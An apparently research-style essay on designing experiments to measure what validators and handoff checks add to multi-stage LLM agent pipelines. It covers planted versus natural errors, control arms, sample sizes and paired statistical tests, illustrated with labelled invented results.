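A check at the end would still have had errors to find. Singh and Pawar appear to have measured survival by searching for the planted numbers, so the surviving errors were still in the final reports as recognisable figures. A check in real use wouldn't have the planted values to search for, but in the first experiment the matcher flagged 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's text. Late correction is harder, because the Writer would also have to revise any percentages and explanations based on the false figure. Early checks may therefore still be better, but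 by much less than 42 points.

The checks also had information that a deployed system would lack. The matcher in the first experiment used three sets of reference values: the benchmark's answers, the evidence that experts had selected from the filings, and the Researcher's text from before the errors were planted. Singh and Pawar describe the handoff checks as the same kind of matcher with a looser tolerance, and mention no other reference values for them. A deployed system would have the filings but would have to find the right passage itself, and it would have neither the answers nor a clean copy of the text.

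Every planted figure differs from the clean copy, so a check against that copy can catch it. But if the Researcher made a mistake in the clean copy itself, the mistake would match the reference and pass. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what such checks can catch than to an estimate of what they would catch in use.

Whether a checker can see the original problem may matter as much as when it checks. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a false intermediate result in the first of four stages that solve arithmetic problems. They tested four small open-weight models with long reasoning switched off. In an exploratory comparison, an inspector that could see the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points more than one that couldn't. For two of the models, the inspector without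 the problem changed no outcomes. For the other two, it lowered accuracy by 13 and 19 points when no error had been planted.

Bu and colleagues also showed the original problem to later stages. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy after a planted error was about 21% when no later stage saw the problem, 53% when the second stage did, and 60% when all three later stages did. They always included the stage closest to the error, so the results don't show whether giving the problem only to the last stage would have worked as well. A single direct call to the same model solved 83% of the problems, while the pipeline solved 57% even with no planted error.

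### Why the product formula gives the wrong answer

Singh and Pawar use the three checks' catch rates to predict how many errors survive. The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% escaped. Multiplying the three escape rates gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding, unit conversions and changes in number format. A more basic problem is that the formula requires each escape rate to be a share of the errors that escaped the earlier checks, while the reported confidence intervals fit rates calculated from all 346 errors.

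The checks overlapped almost completely. The first caught 261 errors, and the second and third added only five, for a total of 266. All three missed 23.1% of the errors, more than twice the share the formula predicts. A smaller share survived because some errors disappeared without a check catching them.

The same problem undermines the claim that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. The third check flagged 10.7% of the 346 planted figures, but only 24.6% were still in the Writer's text when it ran. In the first experiment, where no earlier check had removed any, the matcher flagged 65.0% at the same point.

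Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first check before the others, but they never ran it alone. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the Analyst's text, compared with 92.2% without checks. The larger drop, to 24.6%, came after the second check. The Analyst may have ignored corrections, or may have repeated a false figure to reject it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* documents the latter problem in a 2026 study of trip-planning agents.

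### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planting errors gives an exact denominator for the catch rate and provides enough errors for a precise estimate, even if the system rarely makes errors on its own. It also sets the position of the first error in advance, whereas first-error depth can only measure it after a run. But the experimenter chooses the type, frequency and difficulty of the errors, and these choices can determine the result.

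The finance study planted arbitrary figures, which suits a check that looks for numbers without a match. Natural errors can be quite different. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, turned a 9.44% decline into a 6.83% increase. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, dropped the minus sign in every wrong answer about a change. The error types in *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, include figures from the wrong period, company or metric. A figure from the wrong year still appears in the filing, so a simple matcher may accept it.

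Two studies tested the same detectors on planted and natural errors. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language-model system review research papers. It caught more than 70% of the most serious planted contradictions but only 26% of the real errors in withdrawn papers, even with a lenient standard for a match. The comparison isn't exact, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and some authors gave only vague reasons for withdrawing them. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences.

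Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, tested three detectors on systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. These are the detectors' F1 scores:

| Detector | Planted faults | Natural faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAGLog | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Codex | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The detectors look almost equal on planted faults, but RAGLog, a tool built for this task, is clearly better on natural ones. F1 also falls when faults are rarer, as the natural ones were, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Claude Code flagged the correct stage in 80% of the runs where a planted fault took effect, and Codex did in 87%, but both missed more than half of the naturally faulty stages.

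*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of faulty optimization models on 484 correct cases, 1,266 planted errors and 6,292 model outputs that experts had labelled. On planted errors, a single agent ranked the correct broad category of error first in 72% of cases and a team of specialised agents in 77%. The difference was larger on correct cases, which a test with only planted errors would have left out. The single agent raised false alarms on 52% of them and the team on 15%.

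Experimenters can also check whether planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) cut off faulty solutions just before the first wrong step, generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point, and checked whether the model's actual error was among them. The same test would show whether random shifts of 15% to 40% ever reproduce a Researcher's mistakes.

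### From a catch rate to fewer wrong reports

A catch rate on planted errors can't be read as a reduction in end-to-end errors. Let e be the share of figures that are wrong without planting. Let u and v be the shares of those errors that survive into the final report without and with the checks. False alarms (rate f) and breakage (rate b) also spoil some correct figures. The reduction in the share of wrong figures is then

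e(u − v) − (1 − e)fb

The planted-error study gives 0.445 for u − v, but only for planted errors. The table applies this value to 1,000 figures under invented assumptions about natural errors. In the last three rows, the checks are one-third as effective on natural errors as on planted ones, which is roughly the ratio Teo and colleagues found. In the last two rows, the checks also flag 2% of correct figures, and 30% of these wrongly flagged figures end up wrong.

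| Assumptions | Natural errors | Errors prevented | Errors added | Net reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As effective as on planted errors | 50 | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| One-third as effective | 50 | 7.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| One-third as effective, with false alarms | 50 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, with rarer errors | 10 | 1.5 | 5.9 | −4.4 |

The conversion requires a sample of unaltered runs with every error labelled. An evaluator can use them to measure how often errors occur at each stage, how many the checks flag and repair, and how many would have disappeared without the checks. The last measurement matters because natural errors are often harmless. In the study by Naveed and colleagues, more than a third of the faulty runs still produced a correct answer.

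The evaluator also has to count how often the checks flag correct figures. Singh and Pawar report that only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But 266 is also the number of planted errors the checks caught, so the count seems to leave out flags on other figures. When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most flags wrong, a problem that *HALLMARK* (2026) describes for tools that check citations.

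The number of planted errors also inflates the gain per report. Every report in the study started with two or three errors, and the checks raised the error-free share by 50 points. If only one report in ten started with an error, and that error behaved like a planted one, the share of faulty reports would fall from 6.1% to 1.6%, a useful but much smaller gain of 4.5 points.

### Where to use a limited number of checks

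Planting errors only in the first stage favours the first check, because no later stage adds errors of its own that the check would miss. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a simple formula for pipelines where every stage can add errors. Let m be the share of inputs that are wrong, g the chance that a stage makes a new error, and ρ the share of wrong inputs that a check catches and corrects. The share of wrong outputs is then

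g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

For four stages with g = 5% and ρ = 75%, the formula gives these results:

| Checks | Wrong final results |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.5% |
| Before the second stage only | 15.3% |
| Before the fourth stage only | 8.4% |
| Before each stage after the first | 6.5% |

Here the late check is better than the early one unless its catch rate falls below about 24%, because errors from three stages have accumulated by the time it runs. If all errors come from the first stage, as in the finance study, the early check is better whenever errors become harder to detect at later stages. The best position depends on where natural errors arise, how quickly they become harder to detect and how much later work each correction would undo. The formula is a synthetic model that assumes independent errors, and Anand and Singh don't present it as evidence about deployed systems.

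*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) compares ways of choosing which cases to check, using a synthetic model in which nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. Workers are usually wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share bad evidence. If they are wrong 80% of the time in those cases, checking close votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. If they are wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks. The best policy in the 90% scenario checks unanimous votes first and leaves 6.7% wrong.

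*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) tested a related idea on real reasoning benchmarks. Its system picks one of several cheap validators and uses that validator's score to decide whether to call an expensive one. This gave higher accuracy at lower cost than any single cheap validator. The paper examines which steps deserve an expensive check, whereas the finance study compares correcting an error early with correcting it late.

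## A comparison that isolates the validator

None of the experiments so far has all the arms needed to separate a validator's effect from the other explanations for a pipeline's gain. A company that handles table requests like the shop manager's could run such an experiment itself. It needs a few hundred past requests, a correct result table for each, and seven versions of its system:

| Arm | How it handles a request |
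|---|---|
| One-shot | The model writes one script and the software runs it |
| Resampled | The model writes as many separate scripts as the full pipeline's average cost allows. The gates discard some, and the system delivers the table that most of the rest agree on |
| Planner only | A planner lists the steps and an executor runs them, with no checks |
| Validator only | The model writes one script, the validator checks it, and the model revises it after a flag |
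| Full pipeline | Planner, executor and validator, with a revision after each flag |
| Random flags | The full pipeline, but with flags and messages taken from other requests |
| Perfect validator | The full pipeline, but with flags based on the correct table |

Each question about the pipeline needs its own pair of arms:

| Question | Arms to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the pipeline beat a single pass? | Full pipeline, one-shot |
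| Does it beat a simpler system at the same cost? | Full pipeline, resampled |
| What does planning add without checks? | Planner only, one-shot |
| What does the validator add to this planner? | Full pipeline, planner only |
| Would the validator help without a planner? | Validator only, one-shot |
| Do the flags carry information, or would any retry do? | Full pipeline, random flags |
| How much could a better validator add? | Perfect validator, full pipeline |

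Comparing the full pipeline with the planner-only arm measures the validator's effect, so the experimenter should name this as the main comparison before running anything. Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and about one would look significant at the 5% level even if all the arms were equally good.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) comes closest to this design. The study tested a customer-service agent alone, with a plan, with a sham plan, with a validator, and with everything combined. The sham plan was shuffled words from the company's policy, as long as the real plan. Real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points over sham ones (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), so the plan's content probably mattered, not just the longer prompt. But the combined arm also added memory, repair and tool routing, so comparing it with the planner arm doesn't isolate the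 validator. The study had no resampled arm, no random flags and no perfect validator.

### When the validator needs a plan

Some validators, such as VeriMAP's, can't run without a planner. When testing one of these, the experimenter should leave out the validator-only arm rather than use a different validator in it. The other arms still show what the validator adds to the planner and what the two achieve together.

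Part of the validator can often run without a plan. If a script saves its intermediate tables, ordinary code can check that the columns exist and that a join hasn't added rows. An experiment that uses only these checks as the validator can test all four combinations, which are neither stage, the planner alone, the checks alone, and both.

### What stays the same in every arm

Every arm should use the same model, settings, tools and retry limit (for example, two revisions per request). The one-shot prompt should include the column descriptions, required output names and library versions that the planner sees. PlanCompiler's baselines lacked some of this information, which may explain much of why they performed worse.

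The scorer compares each delivered table with the result of a separate, hand-written query. It should test the values, and test column names only if the request specified them. It must not reuse the validator's checks, or the validated arms will get credit for passing their own checks.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a similar list for comparing seven agent designs: the same 50 tasks, model, tools, time limit and token budget, with ten runs per task in random order. Most of Wei's arms add one feature to the previous arm, which isolates each feature's effect only in combination with the earlier features. The design has no resampled arm. Wei presents the design as a protocol for future work and has no results yet.

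### Starting every arm from the same stored runs

If each arm writes its own plans, the full pipeline may do better just because it drew better plans. Stored runs remove this source of chance:

1. The planner writes one plan per request, and the system saves it.
2. The executor carries out every plan without checks, including plans that the validator would reject, and saves the table after each step. These runs form the planner-only arm.
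3. The validator goes through the saved plans and tables in order. If it flags nothing, the saved result is also the full pipeline's result.
4. At the first flag, the system restores the data as it stood at that point, and the model revises from there.

The full pipeline and the planner-only arm can then differ only on requests the validator flags, so only those need new runs. The random-flags and perfect-validator arms start from the same saved runs. The validator-only arm starts from the saved one-shot scripts.

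In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used stored outputs in this way. Their system rewrites a mathematical proof as self-contained blocks, flags possible errors in each block, and has a final model call decide which flags are real errors. In one ablation, for all 1,600 stored runs, the final call received the same flags as in the full system but had to accept them all. Accuracy at locating errors fell below that of a judge that read the whole proof at once. Since the flags were identical, the loss must come from removing the final review. Some ablations need new outputs, however. To test the checks without the rewriting, Barkallah and colleagues ran new checks on the original steps, keeping the number of calls about the same.

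Comparisons between revision methods also benefit from starting with the same drafts. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), GPT-4o proposed follow-ups to 150 research papers and revised each proposal twice. Feedback that a proposal was too close to the original paper reduced their cosine similarity by 0.087, where 1 means identical direction. A control arm that started from the same drafts and was told only to write an improved version reduced it by 0.045. Comparing the revisions only with the first drafts would therefore have overstated the feedback's effect by a factor of about two. Two other kinds of feedback started from separate drafts, which made their comparisons with the control noisier. The experiment supports using such a control, but it doesn't show that the feedback improved the proposals, because similarity doesn't measure quality.

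If a validator only accepts or rejects finished work, the experimenter can switch it off without rerunning anything. In the customer-service study, Zhang and colleagues ignored the rejections and rescored the same runs. Wrong results accepted as complete rose from 21% to 57% of runs.

Stored runs are valid only if the arms are identical until the first flag. In the experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, telling an executor that its plan had been accepted lowered success even though nothing had checked the plan. The executor should therefore see the same text in every arm until the first flag.

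### A validator that knows nothing

The random-flags arm should cause as many retries as the real validator, but its flags should be unrelated to the requests that receive them. The simplest method is to shuffle the real validator's records so that each request receives the flags and messages from another request with the same number of steps, in the same positions.

Shuffling whole records is better than flagging each step with a fixed probability, because flags tend to cluster on a few requests. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by language models, found that programs rejecting every case of their task produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections. A validator like that uses up every retry on a few requests and never flags most of the others. Spreading flags evenly at the same average rate would be a different treatment, because many requests would get one retry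 each. *MetaShare* (2026) also builds its control by permuting real failure descriptions, which preserves their number, position and typical length.

Random flags test the validator's choice of requests and its messages together. To test the messages alone, an extra arm can keep the real flags and shuffle only the messages. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, did this for Lean proofs, with each failed proof held fixed. These are the numbers of problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved in four attempts, out of 167:

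| What the model saw | Solved |
|---|---:|
| Failed proof, no error message | 18 |
| Failed proof, message from a random other problem | 26 |
| Failed proof, wrong message of similar type and length | 27 |
| Failed proof, correct message | 40 |
| Neither, only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 |

The correct message carried information, since the model solved 13 more problems with it than with the similar wrong one (a difference of 7.8 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 13.8). Yet repair did no better than starting again, because seeing the failed proof reduced the number of problems solved by about as much as the correct message increased it. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 34 of 137 problems with fresh attempts and 12 with the failed proof and correct message. An experiment therefore needs the resampled arm even if its validator beats the random one.

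*JOVE* (2026) uses a different random baseline, which picks steps at random and checks them properly. *JOVE* scored 7.0 points higher than the best version of this baseline. The comparison measures the value of choosing which steps to check, but not the quality of the verdicts.

The perfect validator takes more work than the random one. To match the real validator's reports, a person would have to mark the first wrong step in each saved run that ended with a wrong table, and in each revision that still failed.

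### How many requests the experiment needs

The required number depends on how many requests the validator changes in each direction. Let x be the share that it fixes and y the share that it breaks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of requests is about

7.85 × (x + y − (x − y)²) / (x − y)²

If the validator fixes 8% of requests and breaks 3%, a paired comparison needs about 340 requests. Two independent samples with error rates of 20% and 15% would need about 900 requests each, because differences in difficulty between requests would no longer cancel out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing cut the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 real comparisons between models.

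Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Situation | Fixed | Broken | Requests needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arms share stored runs | 8% | 3% | 340 |
| Arms write their own plans, and chance flips another 5% each way | 13% | 8% | 650 |
| Smaller effect, shared runs | 5% | 3% | 1,560 |

A popular shortcut takes the sample size that a calculator gives for independent samples and multiplies it by one minus the correlation between the arms. Kotawala shows that with three common tools, including G*Power, the result is half the correct sample size. In the first case, the shortcut gives about 170.

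The formula also assumes that the requests are unrelated. If 340 requests come from 34 templates, ten from each, the validator may fix or break most of a template's requests together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation of the effect within a template. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the experiment needs about 640 requests. For one pair of models in Kotawala's data, the correction was much larger, raising the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621, because a few subjects accounted for much of the gap between the models.

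Repeating runs of the same requests does not replace testing more requests. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), four runs of the same task usually agreed, and with only 20 test tasks the uncertainty on a score was about ±0.24.

### Counting what the validator fixed and broke

Suppose the company uses 400 requests, and the planner-only arm gets 80 of them wrong or delivers nothing. With the validator, the number falls to 60. The analysis starts with this table (the company's results, here and in the next part, are invented):

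| | Full pipeline correct | Full pipeline wrong or missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner only correct | 308 | 12 |
| Planner only wrong or missing | 32 | 48 |

The 356 requests with the same outcome in both arms reveal nothing about which arm is better. If the validator made no difference, each of the other 44 would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the formula, which here is

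(32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) = 9.1

This corresponds to p = 0.003. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly, gives 0.004. The two versions can lead to different conclusions in close cases. On one pair of models, Kotawala got 0.049 from the formula and 0.054 from the exact test. *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses the exact test if fewer than 25 results differ, which is a reasonable rule.

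The validator's net gain is 20 requests, or 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 8.2. The interval is more useful than the p-value for deciding whether the validator is worth its cost.

If the company runs each request three times, it doesn't have 1,200 independent results. It should average the difference between the arms for each request, then resample the requests with replacement several thousand times, recomputing the overall difference each time. The middle 95% of those differences form the interval. If the requests come from templates, it should resample whole templates instead of individual requests. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, has functions for clustered standard errors, sample sizes and corrections for multiple comparisons.

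### Two invented outcomes

Here are invented results for all seven arms on the 400 requests:

| Arm | Wrong | Missing | Total errors | Cost per request | Cost per correct result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-shot | 112 | 8 | 120 | 2.0¢ | 2.9¢ |
| Resampled | 92 | 4 | 96 | 6.0¢ | 7.9¢ |
| Planner only | 74 | 6 | 80 | 4.0¢ | 5.0¢ |
| Validator only | 86 | 14 | 100 | 3.0¢ | 4.0¢ |
| Full pipeline | 42 | 18 | 60 | 6.0¢ | 7.1¢ |
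| Random flags | 70 | 24 | 94 | – | – |
| Perfect validator | 0 | 36 | 36 | – | – |

The full pipeline makes 60 fewer errors than one-shot generation, cutting the total in half. Planning alone removes 40 of those errors, and adding the validator removes the other 20. Generating extra scripts at the same cost would have removed 24 of the 60, so the pipeline's structure accounts for the remaining 36.

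Retrying alone isn't enough to reduce errors. The random-flags arm makes 94 errors, 14 more than the planner-only arm. Because most tables are correct, most of its flags fall on correct tables, and it withholds some of those. The real validator must therefore be flagging requests that need it.

Without a planner, the validator also removes 20 errors (from 120 to 100), so in this outcome its effect doesn't depend on the planner. The perfect validator never delivers a wrong table, but 36 requests still end without a correct one because the model can't repair their tables within two revisions. A better validator could therefore remove at most 24 of the full pipeline's 60 errors.

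The validator cuts wrong tables from 74 to 42 but raises missing ones from 6 to 18, so the accountant gains more than the change in the total suggests.

One-shot generation has the lowest cost per correct result, as it often will, because the easiest requests are also the cheapest to get right. The cost of each additional correct result is more useful for this decision. The validator adds 2 cents per request, or $8 in total, and yields 20 more correct tables, so each additional correct table costs 40 cents.

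In a second invented outcome, the one-shot, resampled and full-pipeline arms score the same as before, but the others don't:

| Arm | Errors, first outcome | Errors, second outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-shot | 120 | 120 |
| Resampled | 96 | 96 |
| Planner only | 80 | 62 |
| Validator only | 100 | 116 |
| Full pipeline | 60 | 60 |
| Random flags | 94 | 66 |
| Perfect validator | 36 | 34 |

Now suppose the validator fixes nine requests and breaks seven. The pipeline again halves the errors and beats resampling, but the planner accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The validator's net gain is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.5, and each additional correct table costs $4. Its difference from random flags could also be due to chance. The company should drop this validator, though the perfect-validator arm suggests that one with a better catch rate could still be worthwhile. An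 experiment with only the one-shot and full-pipeline arms would have shown errors halved in both outcomes, without separating the validator's effect from the planner's.

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, found a real case of this kind. A model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm and could retry up to five times after a failure. All arms started from the same 252 stored failures:

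| Feedback on each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---:|
| None | 68.3% |
| Instructions chosen for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions chosen for a different kind of failure | 86.1% |
| The same fixed instructions every time | 86.1% |

Feedback beat plain retries by 17 points and still led at equal token budgets, but the experiment detected no added benefit from diagnosing the failure. The interval for the difference between correct and mismatched instructions runs from −6.3 to 4.8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The instructions were general advice for the task, such as grasping an object before lifting it, and they helped regardless of what had gone wrong. When Aphale and Singh put such advice in the first prompt and also reworded the request, 92.4% of 700 new scenes succeeded within six attempts, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure. A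 validator's messages can therefore contain useful text that belongs in the original prompt.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the main results:

- Wrong and missing results in every arm, as counts, with the number of requests.
- Fixed and broken requests for each comparison, with intervals that treat the request or template as the unit.
- How many wrong and correct results the validator flagged. *FinVerify* (2026) scores acceptances, rejections and abstentions separately, next to a baseline that accepts every answer.
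- Runs in which the validator gave no verdict. In *TeamBench* (2026), verifiers accepted 49.4% of faulty work and rejected 6.6% of valid work, but these rates leave out 942 of 2,025 runs that had no usable verdict.
- Every attempt to run the validator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeating an unreliable check until it passes selects results that passed by luck.
- Tokens, money and time per request, and the cost of each additional correct result.
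- The main comparison chosen in advance, and any other arms or settings the experimenter tried.

Publishing the stored runs would let other researchers test a new validator on the same errors. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes a system built to replay the same tasks and failures with different kinds of feedback.

### A smaller version

With a small budget, the one-shot, planner-only and full-pipeline arms are the most useful because they show whether the pipeline works and how much of the gain comes from planning and from checking. At the invented prices, the model calls for 400 requests would cost $32, almost certainly less than writing the 400 correct tables would. Leaving out arms saves much money only when each run is long and expensive.

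A three-arm comparison can't show whether the validator's flags matter or any retry would have helped, whether spending the same money on more scripts would do as well, or whether the validator would work without the planner. It also can't show whether the remaining errors come from poor detection or poor repair.

The best fourth arm depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to build the pipeline should add the resampled arm. A company that already has the pipeline and wants to know if its validator is informative should add random flags, which need new runs only for the flagged requests. If there are too few flags for that, it is simpler to give both arms one revision and send the validator's report to only one of them. *DeFAb* (2026) plans this comparison for models that explain scientific anomalies, with the same limits on calls and output in both arms. The comparison would show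 what the report adds to a revision, but not whether the validator picks the right requests to revise.
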